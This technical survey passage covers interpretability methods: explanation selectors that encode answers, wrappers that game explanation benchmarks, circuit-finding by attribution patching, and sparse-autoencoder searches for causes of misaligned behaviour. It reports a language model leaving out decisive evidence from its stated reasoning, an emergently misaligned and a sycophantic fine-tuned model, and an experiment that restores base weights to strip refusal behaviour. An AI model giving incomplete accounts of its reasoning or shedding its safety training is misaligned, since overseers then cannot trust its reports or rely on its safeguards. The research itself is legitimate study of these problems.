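Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) call this "encoding" in *Have We Learned to Explain?* They prove that if the input determines the class, and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution of the joint objective keeps at most one input. A selector that keeps more inputs can transmit more than a class. A 28 by 28 image has 785 masks with at most one visible pixel and 307,721 with at most two, which is enough to signal finely graded probabilities.

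Jethani and colleagues also describe a subtler case, in which the selected evidence is real but incomplete. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal value might mean that a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal value might make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the appropriate image, then keep only that image. The predictor can infer from the type of image whether troponin was normal, so keeping the value would add a penalty without improving accuracy. Someone reading the explanation would conclude that troponin didn't matter. Jethani and colleagues call such variables control flow features, and prove that the joint objective favors omitting them.

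Chen and colleagues designed L2X to maximise the information that the selected inputs carry about the answer. *Explaining by Removing* points out that L2X can be interpreted as doing so only if the predictor returns the true probability of the answer given the selected values. In the example with grey corners, that probability is ½, but the predictor returns 0 or 1.

### A predictor trained on random selections

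To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues train a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on random masks that keep each input with probability ½. These masks don't depend on the image, so EVAL-X can't learn a code from them. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it learns the probability of the label given whichever values are visible. One can then give it the inputs the selector chose and check whether it still predicts correctly.

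ROAR, an older test, also retrains a predictor, but on the masks that the explanation method produced, so the new predictor can learn the same code.

REAL-X turns the EVAL-X test into a training method. It trains its predictor on random masks and trains the selector to make that predictor accurate. In the grey-corner example, random masks leave the left corner alone visible equally often for both classes, so the predictor learns to output ½. The selector then scores −0.69 whichever corner it keeps, so encoding the class in the choice of corner doesn't help. It can raise its score only by keeping pixels whose values help to predict the class.

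The table gives percent accuracy on handwritten digits. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimiser and penalty as REAL-X but trains the two networks jointly.

| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's predictor identified the digit from one pixel 96% of the time, while EVAL-X did about as well as guessing. The difference between BASE-X and REAL-X suggests that separate training prevented most of the encoding. But the methods may have shown different numbers of pixels, because Jethani and colleagues chose the smallest selection for each method that kept its accuracy within 5% of the accuracy of a network that saw the whole image. A method that can't encode the digit in its choice of pixels will usually need to show more of them.

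EVAL-X may also be unreliable for very small selections. A random mask over 784 pixels keeps about 392 of them and almost never fewer than 300, so EVAL-X scored L2X's single-pixel selections without having trained on anything similar. The problem was small in tests with only 11 variables, where Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible selections. EVAL-X's AUC was at most 0.027 lower than the AUC from those models.

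In recognising an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy was 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% with EVAL-X. About half the images showed the condition, so 54.0% is close to chance. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank at 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The ranking measures plausibility, since the radiologists judged the images and not what the networks relied on.

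REAL-X was also better at selecting control-flow variables. In three synthetic datasets, the sign of one variable decided which of the others determined the label. REAL-X selected that variable in every example, while L2X selected it in 24 to 62% of them and INVASE in 38 to 47%. However, up to 10.7% of REAL-X's selections were irrelevant variables, compared with at most 3.1% of INVASE's.

EVAL-X's scores barely reflected the missing variable. On the dataset where L2X kept that variable in only 24% of examples, EVAL-X was 68.4% accurate with L2X's selections and 68.6% accurate with REAL-X's. The AUC differed somewhat more, at 0.742 for L2X and 0.774 for REAL-X.

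### Evidence chosen to fit the answer

A predictor trained on random masks ignores the position of the evidence, but a selector can look at the whole input and show the predictor only the part that points to the right answer. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give an example in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* with three independent fair coins, a, b and c. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c = 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c = 0. Someone who sees only a = 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7, because a is irrelevant half the time.

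Suppose a selector may keep one input. The table gives the average log probability that an ideal EVAL-X assigns to the label.

| Selection | Score |
|---|---|
| Always c | −0.69 |
| Always a | −0.61 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = −0.44 |
| c, together with a if c = 1 or b if c = 0 (two inputs) | −0.33 |

Among selections of one input, the one that depends on c but leaves it out scores highest. REAL-X trains its selector on this score, so training favors encoding here. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one input in a similar simulation, its selections matched this pattern on at least 80% of the examples. In a test with images, they matched it on all of them.

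This is consistent with the earlier result that REAL-X always kept the control variable. Adding c to the selection raises the score by 0.12, so if the fixed limit is replaced with a penalty λ per input, REAL-X should keep c whenever λ is below 0.12. Jethani and colleagues used penalties of 0.05 and 0.1 in their synthetic tests. Their data were different, but a low penalty may explain why REAL-X kept the variable in those tests. Joint training would drop c at any penalty, since its predictor can infer c from the selection.

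With text, a selector can exploit EVAL-X even more simply. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues took a classifier's prediction for a film review and highlighted the words most typical of reviews with that prediction, without checking which words the classifier used. EVAL-X was 83.7% accurate with ten highlighted words and 92.4% accurate with 100, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. They count a drop of more than 10% as a sign of encoding, so both selections pass.

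If the evaluator's weights are available, Hsia and colleagues search the review for a single word that makes the evaluator give the desired answer, and the evaluator's accuracy then equals the classifier's exactly. Without the weights, one can train several substitutes for the evaluator and combine their votes, which gave 91.0% accuracy with 100 words.

Typical words such as "dull" and "awful" do indicate a bad review. But if the classifier had relied on an actor's name, this procedure would still highlight "awful" and score just as well. EVAL-X measures how well the selected words predict the label, not whether a particular classifier depends on them.

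### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues define encoding in a way that covers all of these cases. Let v be a set of inputs, x_v their values, and E_v an indicator that equals 1 if the selector keeps exactly that set. The selector encodes if, for selections that occur with positive probability,

P(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v)

The left side is the probability of the label given the values and the fact that the selector chose to show them. The right side is conditioned on the values alone. In the grey-corner example, the two probabilities of class 1 are 1 and ½ when the right corner is visible. In the three-coin example, they are 0.9 and 0.7 when the selector shows a = 1.

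Encoding requires that the visible values leave some doubt about whether the selector would have chosen them, and that the choice add information about the label. A selector that always keeps the same inputs therefore doesn't encode, and neither does one that chooses at random. Keeping c along with a also removes the encoding, because anyone who sees that c = 1 already knows why the selector kept a.

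Puli and colleagues then define two standards for a test that detects encoding. A weak detector gives its highest possible score only to selections that don't encode. A strong detector scores every selection that doesn't encode above every one that does.

ROAR fails even the weak requirement. In the form that Puli and colleagues analyse, it removes the selected inputs and gives a high score if a retrained model can no longer predict the label from the rest. In the coin example, if c = 1 and the selector picks a, ROAR removes a, and the remaining b and c are useless for predicting the label. ROAR therefore gives its top score to a selection that hides c. A related test, FRESH, fails for the same reason.

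EVAL-X is a weak detector of encoding. A selection gets the maximum score only if its visible values predict the label as well as the whole input does, so encoding can't improve on that score. But when the number of inputs is limited, it can be impossible to reach the maximum, and a selection that encodes can then score highest, as in the coin example.

### Penalising the extra information

To get a strong detector, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty for encoding:

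STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · average of I(E_v ; y | x_v)

I is the mutual information between the selector's choice and the label once the values are known. It is zero if the selector doesn't encode. In the coin example, I is 0.10 for the selection that hides c, so with α = 20 that selection's score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5. A score below the negative entropy of the label, which is −0.69 for two equally common classes, is a sign of encoding, because a selection that doesn't encode can't score that low.

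They tested this on images made of four patches. The colour on the left determines which of two animal photographs on the right gives the label, "dog" or "cat". Higher scores are better in every column.

| Selection | Encodes | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the photograph it indicates | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photograph | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
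| Patch whose position signals the answer | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Patch chosen to fit the answer | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The right photograph without the colour | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

Only STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding selections above all three encoding ones. However, it needs learned models to estimate the information, and its penalty in the first row is 0.04, when the true value is zero.

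The guarantee is also weaker than the term "strong detector" suggests, because the α needed depends on how much the selector encodes. The proof by Puli and colleagues implies that, for two equally common classes, α = 20 is certain to detect a selector if the average mutual information exceeds about 0.035. It may miss a selector that encodes less. A strong detector also doesn't measure usefulness. It must rank a selection that always shows the same blank pixel above one that shows the right photograph without the colour, although the photograph is far more informative to a person.

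A model can omit evidence in this way without being trained on a selection objective. Puli and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 short reviews that described a day and a film with one adjective each, then ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They explicitly asked for the sentiment about the film and every word the model had used to determine it. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 chose the correct adjective but left out the ending that determined which adjective was correct. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78. The experiment tested only one model on one sentence template.

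### Better benchmark scores with the same explanations

A benchmark score can also rise when neither the explanations nor the predictions change. Hsia and colleagues showed this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the classifier's confidence after deleting the highlighted words. They define sufficiency as the classifier's confidence on the highlighted words alone minus its confidence on the full text.

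Texts with deleted words are easy to recognise. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to tell whether an input is a complete text, only the highlighted words, or a text with those words missing. In the last two cases, it also identifies which label the classifier had predicted for the complete text. They then added a wrapper that passes complete texts to the original classifier as usual. For other inputs, the wrapper gives the predicted label a probability of 1 if only the highlighted words are present and 0 if those words are missing.

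Suppose the classifier is 70% confident that a review is positive, and 40% confident when the highlighted words are removed. Comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. The wrapper changes the 40% to 0%, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the maximum for an initial confidence of 70%. The table gives the average results on film reviews.

| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness, before → after | Sufficiency, before → after |
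|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 |

With the wrapper, random highlighting scored higher on comprehensiveness than any real method did without it. Classification performance on complete reviews did not change. On some other datasets, performance fell by up to 1.5 points, probably because the detector sometimes misclassified complete texts as altered.

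The wrapper has to be built deliberately, but ordinary training can have a similar effect. The Sufficiency and Uncertainty losses in VisFIS train a model to be confident when it is given only the annotated objects and uncertain when they are missing. If the attribution map highlights the same objects, both benchmark scores can rise because the model has learned how to respond to masked images, even if it treats complete images as before. Comparing this model with an ordinary one on comprehensiveness therefore can't show which relies more on those objects in complete images. Replacing the objects with other realistic ones would be a better test, because the altered images would contain no mask for the model to recognise.

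## Searching a language model for the parts behind a behaviour

Researchers also rank the internal parts of a language model by attribution score to find which ones produce a behaviour. For example, even a small model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Some of its attention heads must pick out the right name, and some connections must carry it to the output. The set of parts that does this is called a circuit.

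The direct way to find a circuit is activation patching. Researchers run the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted one, in which, for example, "Sally" replaces the second "John". They then rerun the original prompt with one part's output swapped for its output from the corrupted run, and measure how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls. This is an ablation whose baseline comes from another input, so the part's output is always one that it produces in normal use.

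Testing each part takes a separate run of the model. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 120 million weights. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) give a harder case, the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla, which has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

### Attribution patching

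Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects at once. Let n be a part's activation on the original prompt, n′ its activation on the corrupted one, and L the loss or other measure of the behaviour. A Taylor expansion around n gives

L(n′) = L(n) + (n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n + terms of second and higher order

Dropping the higher-order terms leaves an estimate of the patching effect:

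L(n′) − L(n) ≈ (n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n, with the gradient taken on the original prompt

Apart from its sign, this is gradient times input with the corrupted run as the baseline. It takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, however many parts there are. The version for connections, called edge attribution patching (EAP), scores the connection from part u to part v by multiplying the change in u's output by the gradient with respect to v's input. Because v's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier parts, the same gradient is used for every connection into v.

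Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. They counted how many runs it took to find the parts with the largest effects and confirm each one by real patching. Attribution patching needed fewer runs than any alternative they tried, such as patching parts in blocks or random subsets. It was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of text, where the swap disturbs much more than one behaviour. However, it gave a few important parts scores near zero, and parts that score too low never get tested. A score that is too high wastes only one run, because patching exposes the error.

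### Saturated attention

Many of the missed parts were queries and keys, the vectors that determine how much weight an attention head gives each position. The head multiplies the query at the current position by the key at each earlier position to get an attention score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is an S-shaped function of its score, flat at both ends.

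Suppose an attention head chooses between two positions with scores of 10 and 0. The first gets a weight of 0.99995. If patching its key lowers the score to −10, nearly all of that weight moves to the other position. But at a score of 10, the slope of the weight with respect to the score is only 0.000045, so attribution patching estimates the change as 20 × 0.000045 = 0.0009, about 1,100 times too small.

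AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues' improved method, computes this step exactly. It puts the patched key or query through the softmax and multiplies the actual change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. Correcting all keys and queries takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In a test where Pythia-12B had to name the country a city is in, this correction accounted for most of the reduction in missed attention parts.

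Hanna and colleagues use a more general remedy, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They blend the word encodings of the two prompts in m steps, z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), where z encodes the original prompt and z′ the corrupted one. The score of a connection is the change in u's output times the average gradient over the blends:

score(u → v) = (change in u's output) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂(input of v), for k = 1 to m

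Averaging over five steps was enough. Averaging helps with plateaus anywhere in the network. It also allows measures of behaviour that plain attribution patching can't use, such as the divergence between the patched model's predictions and the intact model's. On the original prompt the two sets of predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and every gradient is zero.

To test the method, they kept the top-scoring connections in GPT-2 small, patched all the others, and measured the share of the model's performance that remained, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet are"), the circuits from plain EAP were completely unfaithful until they included 1,000 connections. Many of the heads EAP chose received no input from the rest of the circuit, because EAP missed an essential connection from the word encodings to the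 first layer. EAP-IG scored that connection highly. On a task about categories ("diamonds, and other gems"), a version of EAP-IG reached full faithfulness with 2,000 connections, while EAP reached about half. But on the task with Mary and John, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the difference between the two names as their measure, while circuits chosen by real patching quickly passed 0.8.

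EAP-IG's advantage comes from roughly the top 50 connections, where its ranking was closer than EAP's to the ranking by real patching. These are the connections that matter in a search that keeps only a few. Across all connections, EAP-IG's ranking was further than EAP's from the ranking by real patching, and its total error was not consistently smaller.

The method is still in use. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) applies it to find the parts that make language models overstate their confidence, and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) applies it to editing stored facts. The latter says that plain EAP often misses key intermediate parts because of saturation.

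### Effects that cancel

A part can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so patching the part changes the output by 1. If the first-order approximation overstates the indirect effect by only 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

AtP\* handles this with a step called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Suppose the indirect effect in a 12-layer model runs through a single later layer. Blocking that layer gives 10, blocking the part's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. GradDrop divides the sum by 11 instead of 12, to make up for the zero from the part's own layer, and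 gets 1. The result matches the true effect only because of the numbers chosen here, but the part no longer looks negligible.

There is little evidence that cancellation causes such misses. Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons with the largest misses that GradDrop had corrected, and divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The ratio would be 10 in the example above. For two of the neurons it was 5.35 and 12.2, against a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop also matters less when averaging over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on the next. For neurons on a set of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching.

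### Self-repair

Exact patching can also underestimate a part's importance, because the rest of the model may compensate for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

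*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of self-repair inside a single attention head. Suppose three positions have attention weights of ½, ½ and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. Ablating either of the first two attention scores moves its weight to the other position, which has the same value, and the output stays at 1. Ablating both moves the weight to the third position and the output falls to 0, so the two scores behave like the inputs to an OR gate.

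The gradient vanishes for the same reason. If sⱼ is the attention weight of position j, and gⱼ is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, then the gradient with respect to the attention score aⱼ is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ), summed over all other positions k

A term in the sum is large only if position k has a sizeable weight and contributes something different from position j. In the example, the second position contributes the same as the first, and the third has no weight. AtP\* doesn't help, because it is designed to approximate the effect of patching one part, and the actual effect here is zero. EAP-IG should recover some of the missing credit when the corrupted prompt changes both positions, since integrated gradients gives each input of OR a score of ½.

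Gradient interaction modifications (GIM), the method of Edin and colleagues, tries to estimate the joint effect instead. It leaves the forward pass alone and makes three changes to the backward pass:

- **Softmax temperature.** GIM recomputes the attention weights from scores divided by 2, which makes them more even. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, this raises the weight of the third position from 0.3% to 3.9%. The gradient with respect to either of the first two scores depends on that weight, so it no longer vanishes.
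- **Layer normalisation.** Language models repeatedly rescale their internal vectors to a standard size. If an ablation shrinks the vector, the rescaling amplifies whatever is left, which is another form of self-repair. GIM treats the scaling factor as a constant.
- **Products.** If a model multiplies two quantities that both depend on x, gradient times input counts x twice. With x = 3 and the product 4x × 5x = 180, setting x to zero removes 180, but the estimate is 3 × 120 = 360. GIM halves the gradient at such points.

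Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair on every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. They acknowledge that the count depends on arbitrary thresholds for when two positions are similar enough. A stronger result is that, in the cases they identified, ablating the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately.

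Their own tests suggest that the temperature change contributes the least of the three. They removed one change at a time and measured how far the model's confidence fell when they deleted the words that GIM scored highest. For Gemma-2 2B on yes/no questions, the full method reached 0.59, compared with 0.53 without the temperature change, 0.37 without the layer-normalisation change, and 0.09 without the correction for products. Most other models and datasets showed a similar order. These tests scored input words, so the three changes may contribute differently for internal connections.

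The joint effect is the right target for some questions but not others. Someone who wants to know what happens if one head fails needs the effect of that head alone, which a method that credits backups will overestimate. GIM always assumes that a change reaches all the interacting scores, which its developers call naive.

### A benchmark for circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods on the same tasks. Its circuit track uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four tasks: the Mary-and-John sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Each method ranks the connections. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%, patches the rest, and computes

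faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct for the corrupted prompt, and "nothing" is the model with every part patched. The main score, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out parts that lower m can have a higher m than the whole model. A second score, the circuit–model distance (CMD), is the area between the curve and 1. It is best at 0, and faithfulness above 1 worsens it as much as faithfulness below 1.

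The table gives CPR on the public test set, as Edin and colleagues report it. The last column averages over all 11 combinations of model and task.

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | – |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
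| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 2.13 |

Exact patching, which the gradient methods were designed to approximate, came first in only one of the three columns. Mueller and colleagues suggest this could be because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is so slow. They also point out that exact patching tests each connection with all the others intact, whereas the benchmark removes most connections at once. An estimate that is wrong about single ablations can therefore still produce the better circuit.

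GIM's lead is specific to CPR. On CMD it does about as well as EAP-IG, and Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is mainly better at distinguishing helpful parts from harmful ones. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several rankings and filtering out parts with unstable contributions worked particularly well in a public competition on the benchmark.

### Training the ranking itself

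Matryoshka attribution, named after the nested Russian dolls, learns the ranking by trial instead of reading it off a gradient. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, freeze the language model and give each of its parts an adjustable score, which starts at zero. Every training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a budget k at random, between 1 and one less than the number of parts.
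2. Turn the scores s into a soft mask, σ(s + c), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and the constant c makes the mask values add up to k.
3. Run the model with each part's output blended according to its mask value. A part with a mask value of 0.7 contributes 70% of its own output and 30% of its output on the corrupted prompt.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model prefers the original answer more strongly.

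If three parts score 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives them mask values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises every value but never changes their order, so a single ranking has to work for circuits of all sizes. Older mask-learning methods instead add a penalty on the number of parts kept, and must be retrained for each circuit size.

The first training step is almost the same as integrated gradients. All the scores start at zero, so every part has the same mask value, and varying the budget moves all the activations together in a straight line from their corrupted values to their original ones. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores equal integrated gradients, weighted by how often each budget occurs.

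At later training steps, the gradient for each part is computed in a model where the parts that currently rank low are mostly replaced, which is close to the conditions the circuit will have to work in. This makes the training similar to pruning with re-scoring, except that it can undo a mistake, because a part that has fallen in the ranking can rise again.

When parts are redundant, the result differs from a ranking by gradients. If either of two heads is enough and the budget is 1, keeping half of each gives an output of ½ + ½ − ¼ = 0.75, while keeping one whole head gives 1, so training tends to push one head's score to the top and the other's to the bottom. That is right for choosing a small circuit, but the model may still use the second head despite its low score.

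Arora and colleagues report an average CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark's secret test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up, with leads ranging from 46% to 343% across combinations of model and task. This is strong evidence that the training finds parts that raise the score, but weaker evidence that those parts explain the model. An average faithfulness of 5.6 means that, over the range of circuit sizes, the circuits' logit difference in favour of the right answer is several times the whole model's. By the definition of CMD, the circuits' average distance from the model's own behaviour must then be at least about 4.6, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Training maximised the same logit difference that CPR measures, which favours dropping parts that reduce it. Reproducing the model's behaviour would require training the masks on a different loss.

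Arora and colleagues themselves describe other weaknesses of CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can make up for poor ones at others. Large circuits also dominate the score, because half the range of sizes lies above 50% of the connections. A random ranking gets about 0.25 from that half just because the complete model has a faithfulness of 1. The researchers therefore add a measure called compactness, which counts how often the circuit still favours the right answer and gives small circuits much more weight. Matryoshka attribution scores either higher or slightly lower than integrated gradients on this measure, depending on the kind of part. It overtakes integrated gradients if training samples small circuit sizes more often, but this lowers its CPR somewhat.

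In a second experiment, outside the benchmark, Arora and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which refuses harmful requests, with the base model from which Meta trained it. They learned a ranking of which weights to restore to their base values, using a reward for compliance instead of the logit difference. Restoring the 1% of weights that ranked highest raised a score for harmful compliance from 2.6 to 84.0, while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 81.0% to 79.5% and a score for following instructions from 74.7 to 71.7. Choosing the 1% by expected gradients raised the harm score only to 59.5 and lowered the instruction-following score to 47.5. Here the learned ranking separated one behaviour from others that the training had not measured, which a high CPR alone could not have shown.

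### Two million latents and 35 pairs of answers

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also search among the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection. Each direction is called a latent, and many latents correspond to a recognisable topic or tone.

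In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe a search of this kind at OpenAI. They studied a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The model then also behaved badly on unrelated subjects. They typically use an autoencoder with 2 million latents, far too many to test one by one.

They collected prompts that the model sometimes answered acceptably and sometimes not, and sampled 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. For each latent they estimated how much less likely an answer would become if the latent took its average value:

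δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation vector at one word of the prompt, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the latent's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer. If the gradient along d is −0.2 and the activation along d is 3 above average, δ is 0.6. A latent gets a high score only if it influences the answer and its activation is unusual.

They averaged δ over the words of the prompt and subtracted the value for the good answer from the value for the bad one. A latent that supports fluent English, for example, helps both answers about equally, so the subtraction nearly cancels its score. They then averaged the difference over the pairs and kept the 100 latents for which it was largest.

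The researchers then tested each of the 100 latents by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. They suppressed each latent in the misaligned model, strengthened it in a separate, well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. Many of the latents changed the amount of misaligned behaviour more than randomly chosen latents typically did.

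For comparison, the researchers tested the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and the well-behaved one, which was how OpenAI had previously made the shortlist. Fewer of these could steer the model in either direction, and the average change was smaller. The same was true in a second case, which used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. This is to be expected, because a latent can differ between two models without affecting the behaviour in question. The attribution shortlist also needs only one model, although the steering test in the well-behaved direction used another.

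The same latent scored highest in both cases. It was most active on heated political argument, and strengthening it made the model's writing provocative and aggressive. It also produced the most bad behaviour of any latent in either shortlist, increasing misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%.

Steering shows that a latent can cause a behaviour, but not that it did so in the original answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing draw the same distinction between the plain gradient, which finds latents that could produce an answer, and attribution, which finds those that were also active. A shortlist made with the gradient alone might therefore do just as well in the test where they strengthened latents in the well-behaved model. Suppressing a latent in the misaligned model tests more directly what caused its answers.

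They also warn that their formula, like attribution patching, gives a poor estimate on the plateau of an S-shaped function. They mention integrated gradients as a possible refinement but used the simpler formula, so a latent whose effect had saturated could have scored near zero and been left out of the steering test.

### Scores propose, interventions decide

AtP\* and the OpenAI search both use scores that take little compute to make a shortlist, then use real interventions to determine which parts stay on it. Errors in the scores therefore matter less than they do in training, where nothing checks them before the weights change. A first-order estimate can be badly wrong about the size of an effect and still be useful, provided that the important parts make the shortlist. Testing 1,000 of Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron activations on one pair of prompts takes about 1,000 runs, though the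 shortlist would have to be longer to include all of the true top 1,000 unless the scores ranked the activations perfectly.

Interventions test only the parts on the list, so they can't reveal parts it missed. In the OpenAI study, the second shortlist was a partial check, because a powerful latent that appeared only there would have been one the first had missed. The random latents show what the remaining latents are typically like, but a small sample would be unlikely to include a rare strong one.

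To estimate how large an effect the shortlist could have missed, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the parts outside it, many parts at a time. They compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given part with that of the subsets that don't. From these differences they calculate, at a chosen level of confidence, an upper limit on the effect of any untested part. In one of their examples, the test found the largest missed part fairly early. The method relies on the effects of different parts roughly adding up, and it takes less computation per pair of prompts when there are many pairs.

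Redundant parts can fail the test even if they reach the shortlist, because the test patches them one at a time. Testing the top candidates in pairs would catch some of them, but 100 candidates make 4,950 pairs. Averaging the scores over a whole set of prompts can also hide a part that matters for only one name or one kind of prompt.

The choice of units also limits a search, which can return only the heads, neurons or latents that someone has defined beforehand. When Arora and colleagues use autoencoders, they account for this by separately scoring the part of the activation that the latents fail to reproduce. If that part ranks highly, the behaviour depends on something for which the autoencoder has no latent.

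## Splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms

One research programme tries to learn the units from a network's weights rather than use predefined heads, neurons or latents. Its first method used an attribution score to decide which units to train, and its two later methods replaced that score with ablations.

### Components selected by gradient

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It treats all the weights of a trained network as one long list of numbers, θ, and writes the list as a sum of components:

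θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component is as long as θ, so it can include weights from several layers. Ideally, each one corresponds to a single mechanism. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, one component should contain all the weights that store it, even if they involve many neurons in different layers. Removing that component should change the output only on inputs for which the network uses the fact.

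The original network stays frozen while training adjusts the components. For each input x, APD scores every component by

A_c(x) = √( average over outputs o of [ Σ ∂f_o/∂θᵢ · P_c,ᵢ ]² )

The sum is over all the weights i. It is gradient times input with a component in place of the input, and it estimates how much removing the component would change output o. Testing every combination of removals exactly would take far too many runs.

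APD then keeps the highest-scoring components, adds them up and runs the network with the result as its weights. The loss has three terms:

- **Faithfulness:** the squared difference between θ and the sum of all the components.
- **Minimality:** the difference between the original output and the output with only the kept components.
- **Simplicity:** a penalty on the rank of the kept components' matrices. The rank is the number of column-times-row products needed to build a matrix.

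The score therefore determines which components learn from an input. If it selects the wrong ones, the minimality loss trains them to reproduce the output, which tends to raise their scores further. Braun and colleagues also tried penalising the scores directly, but this worked less well in early tests, for reasons they don't know.

### Results on toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. Two compress their inputs into a smaller layer and then reconstruct them, one with 5 inputs and 2 hidden dimensions, the other with 40 inputs and 10 hidden dimensions. APD should find one component per input. The components it found pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, but were only 89% and 94% of the correct size.

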